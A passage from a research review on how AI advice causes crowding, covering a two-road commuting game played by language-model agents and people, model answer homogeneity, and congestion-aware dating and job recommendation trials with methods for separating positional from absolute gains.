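Each morning, every commuter in the game chooses between two identical roads. A road that carries *n* of the *N* commuters takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. The trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road.

The first commuters were 50 AI agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions. Each agent, a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, read the rules, the road it had taken and its travel time on each of the previous five days, and that day's traffic broadcast. The researchers tested four broadcasts, each in ten 60-day runs.

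| Broadcast | Typical travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | About two thirds changed roads each day |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Split fairly evenly |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers would see it and switch | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road, day after day |

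Agents crowded onto the same roads even without a broadcast, because they all reacted to a slow day by switching roads. The tip brought travel times close to the 60.8 minutes expected if agents chose roads by coin flip. The warning then cancelled almost all of that benefit.

When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, each of the 47 took 95.2 minutes. If one of them had switched, it would have been the fourth driver on the other road and taken 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes, but hardly any switched. The researchers let all ten groups continue to day 100, and none escaped this pattern.

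### Why a warning about crowding can cause it

One driver can sensibly stay on the crowded road, reasoning that the other road is empty now but will soon fill up because everyone has just heard about it. If all 50 agents reason this way, nobody moves, the empty road stays empty, and the next morning's broadcast names it again with the same warning. The forecast that the road will fill up is wrong every day because the agents believe it. In one run, 89% of the reasons the agents gave for their choices mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

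Each agent saw only its own last five journeys, which seldom included the fast road, so it may have underestimated how much time that road could save. But this explains only part of the result. When the researchers added the previous day's travel times to the warning, agents still chose the faster road only 13% of the time, and the typical journey fell only to 86 minutes. Adding the same figures to the plain tip raised travel times from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many agents then followed it.

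Warning only some of the agents worked much better. In groups of 20, the researchers gave the warning to some agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest:

| Agents who got the warning | Typical travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 71 minutes |
| 5 of 20 | 65 minutes |
| 10 of 20 | 69 minutes |
| 15 of 20 | 80 minutes |
| 20 of 20 | 95 minutes |

About 70% of agents who saw only travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, which was too many. Only about 4% chose it when all agents got the warning. If both kinds of agent keep choosing at these rates, a group in which about 30% are warned will split evenly between the roads.

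These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the warning's benefit was positional. Suppose only one agent in 20 got the warning and always avoided the less crowded road. About six of the other 19 would choose the same road, so that agent's journey would take about 47 minutes, 24 less than the 71 that agents averaged without the warning. When all 20 got it, they took 95 minutes, 24 more than without it. The low-share gain is therefore about 24 minutes, the absolute part is −24 and the positional part is 48. An individual trial that warned one agent per group would have shown only the gain.

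### Models that crowded less, and one that needed no warning

The warning increased travel time less with other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided the recommended road about three quarters of the time when they got only the tip. The warning made them avoid it more often but also made the split between the roads steadier from day to day. These effects partly cancelled out, and average travel time rose by only 3 to 5 minutes.

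Travel times with the warning were also shorter when GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, averaging 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, compared with about 92 in the matching runs without reasoning. The warning's wording also affected travel times. One paraphrase gave 83 minutes, although stronger wording didn't eliminate the pattern.

Reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem, however. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road after receiving only the plain tip, and the average journey took 92 minutes. Adding the warning made no consistent difference. In the run that Ezaki and colleagues checked, 88% of Luna's stated reasons after the plain tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for the older model. A model that predicts other drivers' reactions unprompted may therefore make the same mistake without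 a warning.

### People who disagreed, and people who shared the road with agents

The researchers then recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus of up to £2 for short journeys. Average travel time was 62.0 minutes in groups that saw yesterday's times and 61.8 in groups that got the tip and warning, about the same as the 62 minutes expected if players had chosen by coin flip.

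People did well because they responded differently to the same tip. Some followed it almost every day and others almost never did, so on average they followed it 51% of the time. Among those who got the warning and answered a questionnaire, 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch. By contrast, 98 of 100 GPT agents in groups of the same size followed the tip on less than a tenth of days. The people and agents played at different times and only the people were paid, but these differences could hardly explain a gap of more than 30 minutes.

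Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents. Everyone got the tip and warning, and the people knew that some players were AI but not how many.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | How often people took the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 65% |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 83% |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 91% |

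If 15 agents use one road and five people use the other, the agents take 80 minutes and the people take 40. The people in these groups came close to that, and they couldn't have balanced the roads. They don't seem to have understood why their road was fast. On average, people guessed that 63–69% of the players were AI, whether the true figure was 25% or 75%. They apparently just stayed on the faster road. In the groups with 15 agents, the share of people following the tip rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten.

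The average journey across the whole group took 71 minutes with 15 agents, much less than the 96 minutes in groups made up entirely of agents. But if the agents had been driving on behalf of clients, the clients would have lost 20 minutes a day compared with an even split, while people who chose for themselves gained 16. A similar effect may have occurred in the Danish job-search trial, where unadvised people did slightly better where more of their rivals had advice.

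### Ideas that lose value when others have them

A slogan or an essay opening is worth less if many other people have come up with much the same thing, even though ideas, unlike roads, have no limited capacity. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose a way to estimate this loss before anyone uses the AI model.

The crowding coefficient Δ is the average similarity between two of a model's answers to a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the average similarity between two people's unaided answers. It is zero if the model's answers are no more alike than the people's. When 95 people wrote slogans for a new smartphone, the average similarity between two people's slogans was about 0.60. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it was about 0.93, so Δ was 0.33.

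If *X* other people use the same model, Azad and Baten put each user's loss at

γ(1 − e^(−*X*Δ))

where γ is what it is worth to have a distinctive idea. The formula treats every other user as a fresh chance of an overlap, and e^(−*X*Δ) is the chance of avoiding them all. With five other users and a Δ of 0.331, that chance is e^(−1.655), or 19%, so the expected loss is 81% of γ.

| Task and model | Δ | 1 other user | 5 others | 10 others | 25 others |
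|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans, GPT-5.4 | 0.331 | 28% | 81% | 96% | almost 100% |
| Short stories, GPT-5.4 | 0.186 | 17% | 61% | 84% | 99% |
| Slogans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.132 | 12% | 48% | 73% | 96% |

These percentages are less exact than they look. Δ is a difference in average similarity, but the formula uses it as the probability that two ideas collide. A more direct measure of collisions can give a much smaller loss. In another task, people and models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, and the researchers sorted the answers by underlying idea. On that measure, Δ for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is at most 0.062, so its loss with ten other users is at most 46%, compared with 76% on the main measure.

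The formula is also of little use for a model with millions of users. Any Δ above zero eventually produces a total loss as the number of users grows, so a slightly repetitive model looks as bad as a very repetitive one. In a large enough crowd, people's own ideas also overlap. If two unaided people had the same idea 10% of the time, each person would already have a 93% chance of matching at least one of 25 others, leaving little distinctiveness for a model to reduce.

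The coefficient is more useful for comparing ways of running the same model. When Azad and Baten told GPT-5.4 to write slogans as people with 32 different personalities, Δ fell to about 0.03. This reduces the estimated loss with ten other users from 96% to about 26%.

### How often models give the same answer

How often two people get the same recommendation matters most for advice about jobs or investments. The closest measurement comes from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, in which Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a car manufacturer. In one version they could give any valid answer, and in another they aimed to give a different answer from an unseen partner.

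| Chance that two answers match | Same model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Trying to differ | 27% | 9% | 4% |

At the rates in the first row, someone who asked a model to name a city would on average get the same answer as 580 of 1,000 other users of that model. About 370 would match if the others all used different models, and about 140 would if everyone chose cities themselves. Using a variety of models therefore reduces the overlap, but still leaves much more than human choice does. Models also match less often when they try to avoid it, though two copies of one model still did so 27% of the time. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports a related failure, in which agents competing for a limited resource in a version of the El Farol problem coordinated no better than people or simple rules.

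Most other studies compare whole answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. For 79% of the questions, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82.

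Those numbers are less alarming than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same question typically have a similarity score of 0.70–0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Pairs above 0.8 were still two to three times as common in the original data as among pairs expressing different ideas, so some of the sameness is real. When the researchers classified 750 AI-written metaphors about time by content, 80.5% compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they would make it today.

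Whether models are becoming more alike depends on what researchers compare. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when they suggested unusual uses for objects, and from about 0.34 to 0.32 on real users' questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that whole answers from different models became 10% more alike between 2024 and 2026. But when they matched the answers sentence by sentence, the differences grew by about 10%. Each model's own answers also became more repetitive on most of their 25 measures.

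Both trends could matter for advice. If models agree that job seekers should move into health care but differ on which role, people will spread across roles within a field that is still too crowded. And if a model increasingly repeats itself, the number of people who use it matters more than the number of rival models.

Models do seem to share some broad recommendations. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when questions called for five suggestions on what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in or what kind of company to start, 57–86% of the answers included AI, usually at or near the top. But this is a shared theme, and two people directed towards AI may still apply to different employers. The details also vary between repeated answers. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked a model the same financial questions five times, it gave somewhat different amounts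 to save or invest.

### From two roads to real advice

The agents in the road game carried out their own decisions, whereas a chatbot's user can ignore its advice. Suppose that 65% of drivers obeyed advice to stay on one road, about the share who said they followed a chatbot's career advice in the British trial. If the rest split evenly, crowding would still slow traffic, but the average journey would take about 77 minutes instead of the 100 it would take if everyone obeyed.

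Low stakes make the results harder to apply. The agents had nothing to lose, and the people could lose at most £2. A real commuter who could save more than an hour a day would probably try the other road at least once. But someone with a single chance at a university place might be less willing to gamble on an option that everybody else seems to avoid.

People in the mixed groups also had 40 rounds to learn, and they saw the result a few seconds after each choice. A Chinese student submits one list of programmes a year, and someone who retrains as a care worker may need months to discover that too many others did the same. Neither can find the less crowded option by quick trial and error, as the players did.

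The game also has only two roads, so everyone who avoids one must take the other. A job seeker who hears that too many people are applying to one employer can choose from many others, so those who heed the warning may spread out, as the warned families in Chile could. A warning is more likely to backfire when it leaves people with one obvious alternative.

The prompt probably made crowding more likely, because it told every agent to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. Few people mention their rivals when they ask a chatbot where to apply. But a company could easily use the method to test whether its model steers job seekers to the same employers. It could ask the model one job seeker's question a thousand times, then ask it questions from a thousand similar job seekers, and count how many answers name the same employer.

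## Experiments that ration or redirect attention in job search and dating

A company that finds its model sending a thousand job seekers to the same employer could have the model recommend different employers to different people, or give job seekers a way to show which job they want most. Researchers have tested both ideas in online dating, where popular people's attention is scarce.

### Two virtual roses

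A message that takes no effort to send is weak evidence of interest, because the sender may have sent the same one to everybody. *Propose with a rose* (Lee and Niederle, 2014) tested whether a limited supply of signals would help. A South Korean dating company ran two online events for the study in 2008, with 613 participants. Each person could ask up to ten others for a date using a standard note, and could attach a virtual rose to show special interest. Most people had two roses, but a randomly chosen fifth had eight. Recipients could accept up to ten proposals.

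A rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. This estimate compares proposals that the same person received and adjusts for the company's rating of each sender's desirability. Without these adjustments, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Roses helped most when the sender was more desirable than the recipient, who might otherwise have doubted that the interest was serious. Roses had no effect on whether the most desirable recipients accepted.

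Women with eight roses got an average of 0.71 dates from their own proposals, compared with 0.38 for women with two. The roses probably don't explain all of that gap. People with eight roses sent about four more than people with two, and at 3.3 percentage points each, four roses would add only about 0.13 dates.

These gains could still be positional if a recipient who accepts a proposal with a rose turns down someone else. To check, Lee and Niederle looked at 97 recipients of middling desirability who had received no more than three proposals. Those who got at least one rose accepted 0.26 more proposals than those who got none, which suggests that roses added dates instead of just shifting them from one proposer to another. But the result was significant only at the 10% level and came almost entirely from men. Roses also weren't randomly assigned to recipients, so those who got one may have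 had more proposals to choose from.

Recipients accepted fewer than one proposal on average, though they could have accepted ten, so there was room for extra dates. But accepting only meant that the company sent the two people each other's phone numbers. If they had little time to meet, some of the added "dates" may have replaced later ones.

Both events gave everyone at least two roses, so the experiment can't show how many dates people would have had without any. But it suggests why a rationed signal can keep its value when everyone has it. With only two roses, each person has to choose who gets them, and that choice is informative no matter how many other people are also choosing. If everyone had ten roses, they could attach one to every proposal, and a rose would no longer convey any information.

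Advice about using roses is more likely to lose its value. More than 30% of proposals to the most desirable people carried a rose, and Lee and Niederle argue that senders would get more dates by giving those roses to other people. A chatbot could easily pass on this tip, and if everyone followed it, people of middling desirability would receive many more roses and each might impress them less.

### Choosing whom to show to whom

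A dating app can also redirect attention by choosing which profiles people see. Suppose a man has a 60% chance of liking Anna's profile, but she has only a 2% chance of liking his. He and Beth each have a 30% chance of liking the other's profile. He is more likely to like Anna's profile, but a match requires both people to like each other, and the chance of that is 1.2% with Anna and 9% with Beth.

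In *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) found that each recent match made a user at least 3% less likely to like the next profile. They designed an algorithm that accounts for this pattern and for the likely choices of both people in a potential match. A large American dating app used the algorithm for everyone in Houston for a week in August 2020 and kept its usual one in Austin and Dallas.

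| | Week before | Week of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Likes in Houston | 11,083 | 10,091 |
| Matches in Houston | 704 | 890 |
| Matches in Austin and Dallas | 2,014 | 2,004 |

Rios and colleagues estimate that the algorithm increased matches by about 27%, and a second test, in Austin, also showed a large increase. The Houston test would have looked like a failure if success had been measured by likes.

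Because everyone in the city got the new algorithm, matches that some users gained at others' expense cancel out in the total. The 27% is therefore an estimate of the absolute part of the gain. But it rests on one city and one week at a time, and the total doesn't show whether popular or overlooked users got the extra matches.

Little of the increase seems to be a temporary boost from using up old likes, which the algorithm could do by showing people the profiles of users who had already liked them. Of the 186 extra matches in Houston, about 169 came from likes that users made during the same week.

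Redirecting attention probably matters most when people agree about who is attractive. *MODE* (2026) found in simulations that a method designed for two-sided markets produced more matches than simpler ranking methods, especially when preferences were widely shared.

Neither the rose experiment nor the Houston test involved AI-written profiles or messages, so they provide no evidence that such help gets people more dates. Any gain from a profile that stands out would probably be positional, as with cover letters. AI could also make it easy to write everyone a message that sounds personal, which would make a limited signal such as a rose more useful.

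### Three job seekers and three jobs

Job recommendations have a similar problem. An ordinary recommender ranks vacancies separately for each person, so it may put the same vacancy at the top of thousands of lists. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are looking for work and there are three vacancies. The table shows the chance that each employer would find each of them suitable. An employer with several suitable applicants picks one at random.

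| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | **50%** | 20% |
| Ben | **60%** | 30% | 20% |
| Chloe | 50% | 40% | **45%** |

Ana, Ben and Chloe would each do best to apply for job A if the others did not. If all three apply for it, the employer has a 92% chance of hiring someone, but the other two jobs stay empty. Ana and Ben each have a 33% chance of being hired, and Chloe has a 26% chance. If the recommender sends them to the jobs in bold instead, their chances are 50%, 60% and 45%, and expected hires rise from 0.92 to 1.55.

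Finding the best arrangement for many people is a problem in optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that originally dealt with the cheapest way to move goods from several sources to several destinations. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the cost of recommending job *j* to person *i*, which is high when they are a poor match, and let *f*ᵢⱼ be the share of all recommendations that link the two. The recommender chooses the shares to minimize

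Σ *f*ᵢⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ

while giving every person the same total share and every job the same total share. The second condition prevents it from sending everyone to job A. In the example, if the cost is 100% minus the figure in the table, the solution is the arrangement in bold.

Bied, Perennes and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport*, trained a model to score how well people and jobs matched, then used optimal transport to spread the recommendations across jobs. They tested this on French records of 110,000 job seekers and 14,200 vacancies in logistics. The table compares three ways of choosing each person's top ten jobs.

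| Method | Vacancies in at least one person's top ten | Hired people whose actual job was in their top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 25% | 31% |
| One of the strongest spreading settings | 58% | 20% |
| Random choice | 100% | 0.2% |

Spreading out the recommendations brought many more vacancies to someone's attention but was worse at predicting which jobs people took. Lower accuracy doesn't quite mean worse advice, because people took those jobs when nobody had spread the recommendations. The test couldn't count a hire that would have happened only if the recommender had pointed someone to a less crowded job. But even perfect spreading would have left almost eight job seekers for every vacancy.

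Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues (2023), in *ReCon*, built the spreading into the training of the model. Their objective is

*O*(model) + λ*O*(congestion)

where the first term penalizes poor predictions, the second penalizes sending too many people to the same jobs, and λ sets how much the second counts. On data from a Flemish employment service and the job site CareerBuilder, some values of λ spread recommendations more evenly with little or no loss of accuracy. These tests also used past applications, so they can't show whether anyone would have found work sooner.

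### Field trials in France and Sweden

Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) tested a congestion-aware recommender on real job seekers in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*. In November and December 2019, the French public employment service emailed about 530,000 people links to firms it expected would be hiring, whether or not they had advertised a job. Another 270,000 people got no email. The researchers chose the recommendations with a model that favoured firms with high predicted hiring, avoided occupations too far from a person's own, and assumed that each extra application to a firm would produce fewer hires than the one before.

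The emails had little effect on employment over the next four months. The share of people who found a short-term job rose by 0.14 percentage points, or about 1%, which was significant only at the 10% level. The share who found any job did not clearly change. *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, the researchers' earlier write-up, instead emphasized a 2% increase in job finding among women. Both effects are small enough to treat with caution.

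The recommendations seem to have been good. Applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm on the service's site. But the emails led to only about one extra application for every 100 recommendations. People in the British chatbot trial reported following career advice far more often, so a chatbot that recommended the same firms might have a larger effect and cause more crowding.

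To measure crowding, the researchers randomly chose some firms to be recommended about twice as often as others. Applications seemed less likely to succeed as a firm received more of them, but the estimate was imprecise. Few people acted on the emails, which produced roughly one extra application per firm on average, so even the firms recommended more often were hardly more crowded than the rest.

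*How can AI improve search and matching* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a test of a recommender on Sweden's largest online job board. The recommender used people's past clicks to suggest vacancies, and people who saw the suggestions clicked and applied more. *How can traditional AI improve search and matching*, an abstract of the same research, reports that their employment was 0.6% higher. That average doesn't show whether they took jobs from other people. Suggestions based on the clicks of similar people could also cause crowding, as comparable suggestions apparently did in Denmark.

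Other French work suggests that crowding matters. *Designing labor market recommender systems* reports that an AI recommender for the employment service increased congestion, which greatly reduced its performance, and that optimal transport recovered much of the loss. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ranked vacancies by how much a person would value the job and how likely she was to get it. Recommendations based on this idea produced many more clicks and applications in a field experiment. But the ranking treats each person's chance of being hired as fixed, however many people get the same suggestion.

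### What each remedy saves and costs

| Remedy | What it saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ration a signal | Time that employers or popular users would spend on people with little interest | People can show special interest in only a few places, and may choose badly |
| Spread recommendations | Wasted applications to crowded jobs, and vacancies that nobody notices | Some people get a job that suits them less well |
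| Randomise | The need to predict what other people will do | Good matches, unless the options are about equally suitable |
| Tell users how many others got the same tip | The need to choose for them | Some or all of the benefit, if too many people react in the same way |

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, sending each of them to a job at random would produce about 1.08 expected hires, slightly more than sending them all to job A but far fewer than the 1.55 from matching them carefully. Randomising is more attractive when several options are almost equally good. If two jobs suit a thousand people equally well, a chatbot can pick one at random for each person without giving anyone a worse match.

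Telling people about the competition leaves the choice to them, but they have to guess how others will react. In the road game, a warning led almost every AI agent to choose the same road. Advisers may get better results by controlling who sees the information. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues (2022) in which a dating market worked better when the platform controlled what users learned about demand.

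A chatbot company can ration signals only if employers agree to recognize them. It can spread or randomize its own recommendations, but it doesn't know how many people rival chatbots are sending to the same employer. A job site can at least count applications. Mashayekhi and colleagues describe a system proposed for LinkedIn that would rank a job lower when it was likely to get too many applications and higher when it was likely to get too few.

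Spreading people out also works better when the less crowded option has unmet demand. In the French trial, applications were 1.5 times as likely to succeed in a person's own occupation as in a neighbouring one. But applications to firms with above-median predicted hiring were 3.4 times as likely to succeed as those to other firms. Sending someone to a nearby occupation could therefore improve their chances if the firm there was hiring much more.

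### When spreading gives someone a worse tip

A recommender that sends Ana to job B gives the best advice for her as well as for the group, though it could be accused of holding back a better tip. She has a 50% chance at job B, and would have a 60% chance at job A only if nobody else applied. Her chance at A falls to 42% if the recommender sends Ben there too, and to 33% if it gives everyone the same tip.

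The objection is harder to answer if B suits Ana less well and her chance there is only 35%. Sending her to B still produces the most hires overall, 1.40, but competing with Ben for A would raise her chance by 7 points and lower his by 18. An adviser working for Ana alone should tell her to apply for A, while a public employment service has to consider Ben too.

A coin flip could make this fairer. If the recommender randomly sends one of them to job A and the other to B, Ana's average chance is 47.5% and Ben's is 45%. Both are better than the 42% they would each have if both applied for A, and expected hires fall only slightly, to about 1.38. Both could reasonably agree to the flip beforehand, but the loser would still have a reason to apply for A, and a rival chatbot that recommended doing so would undo the arrangement. Spreading applicants out is therefore easiest to sustain when the job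 recommended to each person is also their best choice, given where the others are applying.

New York's high-school admissions show how this could work with real applicants. Some middle schools send few pupils to high-performing high schools. Chiang and colleagues wanted to tell students from these schools about nearby programmes likely to admit them. They used the previous year's records to simulate what would happen if 20% of students followed the advice.

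| Method | Students who get a recommendation | Admission rate at recommended programmes | Students who get a recommended place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend every suitable programme | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Limit recommendations per programme | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Limit them, and spread them across students | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The last method gave priority to students with few other options. About 1,600 students lost a recommendation they would otherwise have received, but 147 more students got a place at a recommended programme. Among students with only one suitable programme nearby, the admission rate at recommended programmes rose from 52% to 76%. Unlimited recommendations were worse for these students because they would often have applied to a programme that was already full.

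The researchers then tested the method in the 2025–26 admissions round. Among 444 students who received recommendations, 5.6% got a place at a recommended programme. Among 822 similar students who received none, 3.3% got a place at a programme the method would have recommended. The difference was significant only at the 10% level. No recommended programme rejected any of the advised students, but with only 444 students advised in a city where about 72,000 had applied to high schools the year before, there might have been little crowding even without the limits.

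## Separating the absolute from the positional part of an outcome score

To separate the absolute and positional parts of a score, an evaluator needs outcomes from markets where different shares of people had the advice. The Danish dashboard trial provides these, and its estimates for suggested occupations show how to calculate the split and how uncertain a precise-looking result can be.

### Three numbers from one trial

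The low-share gain in yearly earnings is simply the coefficient α in the regression by Altmann and colleagues. To get the absolute part, an evaluator adds the change for unadvised people as the local share goes from zero to one (γ) and the change in the gap between advised and unadvised people (δ):

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 18,412 + 7,915 − 26,198 = 129 kroner

The positional part is the remaining 18,283 kroner, or about 99% of the low-share gain. At the average share of 66%, an individual trial would have measured a gap of 18,412 − 26,198 × 0.66, or about 1,121 kroner, which is neither the absolute part nor the positional part.

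| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would one person gain if nobody else had advice? | 18,412 kroner |
| What would the average person gain if everyone had advice? | 129 kroner |
| How much more do advised people earn than unadvised people when 66% have advice? | about 1,121 kroner |

The relevant figure is 18,412 kroner for a job seeker who hears of the advice before anyone else, and 129 kroner for a ministry deciding whether to show the advice to the whole country. Someone who takes up the advice when two thirds of her rivals already have it would gain 1,121 kroner.

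Although the gap and the absolute part are both small here, one can't be substituted for the other. In the draw for ten jobs, the gap was 5 points even though the absolute part was zero.

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) makes the same distinction in another field. A trial that treats half its participants can estimate the effect of treating one person when about half of the others are also treated. To estimate the effect of treating only one person, or everyone, researchers need further assumptions, for example that people in one cluster don't affect people in another.

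### Why 99% is too exact

The same formula gives quite different splits for the trial's other outcomes.

| Outcome over 12 months | Low-share gain | Absolute part | Positional part | Positional part as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 18,412 kroner | 129 kroner | 18,283 kroner | 99% |
| Hours worked | 82.3 | −18.2 | 100.5 | 122% |
| Chance of finding a job | 4.1 points | 0.7 points | 3.4 points | 83% |

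The more likely explanation is that each absolute part is a small difference between large, uncertain numbers, although giving everyone the advice could conceivably help more people find jobs while reducing total hours.

The margin of error for the 129 kroner depends on how the errors in the three coefficients are correlated, which Altmann and colleagues don't report. If they were uncorrelated, the standard error would be about 9,300 kroner. It is probably smaller, because errors in α and δ tend to offset each other. But even if it were half that size, the data would be compatible with anything from a loss of about 9,000 kroner to a gain of about 9,200, or 6% of average earnings either way. If the low-share gain is right, the positional part could then be between half and one and a half times that gain. Much of the gain is therefore probably positional, but we can't tell from the trial whether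 a full roll-out would help or harm.

The answer also depends heavily on γ, the uncertain benefit to unadvised people. If γ were zero and the other two estimates stayed the same, full adoption would cost the average person 7,786 kroner.

No area had a local share below 10% or above 91%, so any estimate outside that range is an extrapolation. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting only the change within the range, over which advised people's earnings fall by about 14,800 kroner. Another check is to use the grouped results, in which the gain from seeing suggestions fell 92%, from 12,746 kroner in low-share areas to 979 kroner in areas where over three quarters of people had advice.

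Finally, the local share includes everyone who saw any of the three versions of the dashboard, so "full adoption" describes a country where a third of job seekers see suggested occupations, a third see vacancy counts and a third see both. The formula gives absolute parts of 129, 1,087 and 2,202 kroner for these groups, respectively. The average is 1,139 kroner, which is less than 1% of earnings. The formula gives no estimate for a country where everyone sees only the suggestions, which is closer to what would happen if one chatbot gave everybody the same kind of tip.

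### Who loses if the user wins

Few evaluators can vary the share of people advised across a whole country. Without such a trial they must rely on stronger assumptions, but they can start by asking who loses if the user wins, which requires no data.

Suppose an interview tip gets Dana a job that Eli would otherwise have had. Eli then takes a job that would have gone to Farah, and so on. If the chain ends with someone who stays unemployed, Dana's gain is positional. If it ends with someone filling a job that would have stayed vacant, one more person has work, and the gain is at least partly absolute.

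This method assumes that the evaluator can follow the chain to its end. Someone who stops at Eli will conclude that almost every new job is positional. The evaluator can also easily miss losers who weren't competing at all, such as the Chilean savers whose pension funds moved money into cash because other people kept switching. Even a correct answer identifies only the kind of gain, not the size of each part.

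### Capacity as a ceiling

An evaluator who knows how many places exist can put an upper limit on the absolute part. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 1,000 training places, of which 950 usually fill. A small individual trial finds that advice raises an applicant's chance of getting in by 4 percentage points. If everyone follows the advice, at most 50 more people can get in, which raises the average chance by 0.5 points, so at least 3.5 of the 4 points are positional. If the college would respond to better applications by adding 100 places, the limit rises to 1.5 points.

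The research survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) reports that in the simulations of informed school choice in Chile, limited places halved the average improvement in school quality for poor families, and the schools' response then restored part of it.

The ceiling assumes that every place is equally valuable, so it misses any benefit from sending people to places that suit them better. It also assumes that the evaluator has drawn the right boundary around the market, so it misses places that applicants free up elsewhere, such as the office job that opens up when an office worker moves into care. The ceiling is of little use when many places go unfilled. On Freelancer.com, fewer than half of the coding jobs led to a hire, so almost any gain could be absolute under the ceiling. It also sets no lower limit, because crowding can leave more places empty than before.

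### Following competitors as well as users

Most companies record what happens to their own users. To detect displacement, they would also have to record what happens to the people competing with those users and average the change across both groups.

Losses to rivals are hard to detect because they are spread across many people. Suppose 500 users get 20 extra jobs that would otherwise have gone to a group of 10,000 rivals, 30% of whom would normally find work. The rivals' success rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves the rate for a group that size by about 0.5 points, so a researcher who tracked every rival perfectly could still miss the loss.

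It may be better to follow the people most likely to have lost out. An employer often knows who came second, and a university with a waiting list knows who would have had the next place. If a company traced 20 runners-up and found that 15 had comparable jobs within three months, the displacement would look much less serious than if only five had, although those 15 may have displaced other people.

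Any such comparison also assumes the researcher knows how rivals would have fared without the advice. Comparisons with similar markets help if advised people don't compete there too.

### Match quality, retention and time

The effect of advice can have an absolute part even when the number of hires stays the same, if people end up in jobs that suit them better. Suppose employers fill 100 jobs with or without the advice, but with it, 66 of the people they hire are still there a year later instead of 60. The six extra lasting matches would not show up in a count of hires, but they save employers the cost of hiring again and workers another job search. Performance ratings could also help measure how well workers suit their jobs, and course completion could do the same for students and their courses.

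Retention is a good measure only if people stay because the job suits them. They may also stay because nobody else is hiring, so a weak economy can make poor matches look good. An improvement among users can also be positional. If advice helps the best candidates find the best employers, other employers may end up with worse matches, so the evaluator has to measure retention across the whole market.

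The calculation should include time spent because people can lose time even when nobody gains a place. If a tool saves each of 1,000 applicants two hours and hires don't change, the absolute part includes 2,000 saved hours, provided the applicants keep that time for themselves. If they use it to send more applications, as Tullock's theory of contests would predict, they save no time and employers have more to read. Software logs aren't enough to tell which happened, because they record how quickly someone wrote a letter but not how many more she then wrote by hand.

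### Fitting a model of the market

A researcher who knows the allocation rules can sometimes calculate the effects of full adoption without observing it. Munro (2025) does this in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* for Chilean schools, where an algorithm matches children to places using their families' ranked lists. He examines whether telling parents how well schools perform gets more low-income children into schools in the top half.

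Munro first estimated how knowing their school's performance category changed parents' lists, using a survey that asked whether they knew it. Among low-income families, 36% of the uninformed put a top-half school first, and the share was 2.3 percentage points higher among the informed. Munro then calculated which applicants each school could admit if every family had the information and if none did.

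| How low-income families' access to top-half schools changes | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Informed families compared with similar uninformed families | 1.30 points | 0.32 |
| Everyone informed compared with nobody informed | 0.54 points | 0.36 |
| Difference between the two estimates | 0.76 points | 0.38 |

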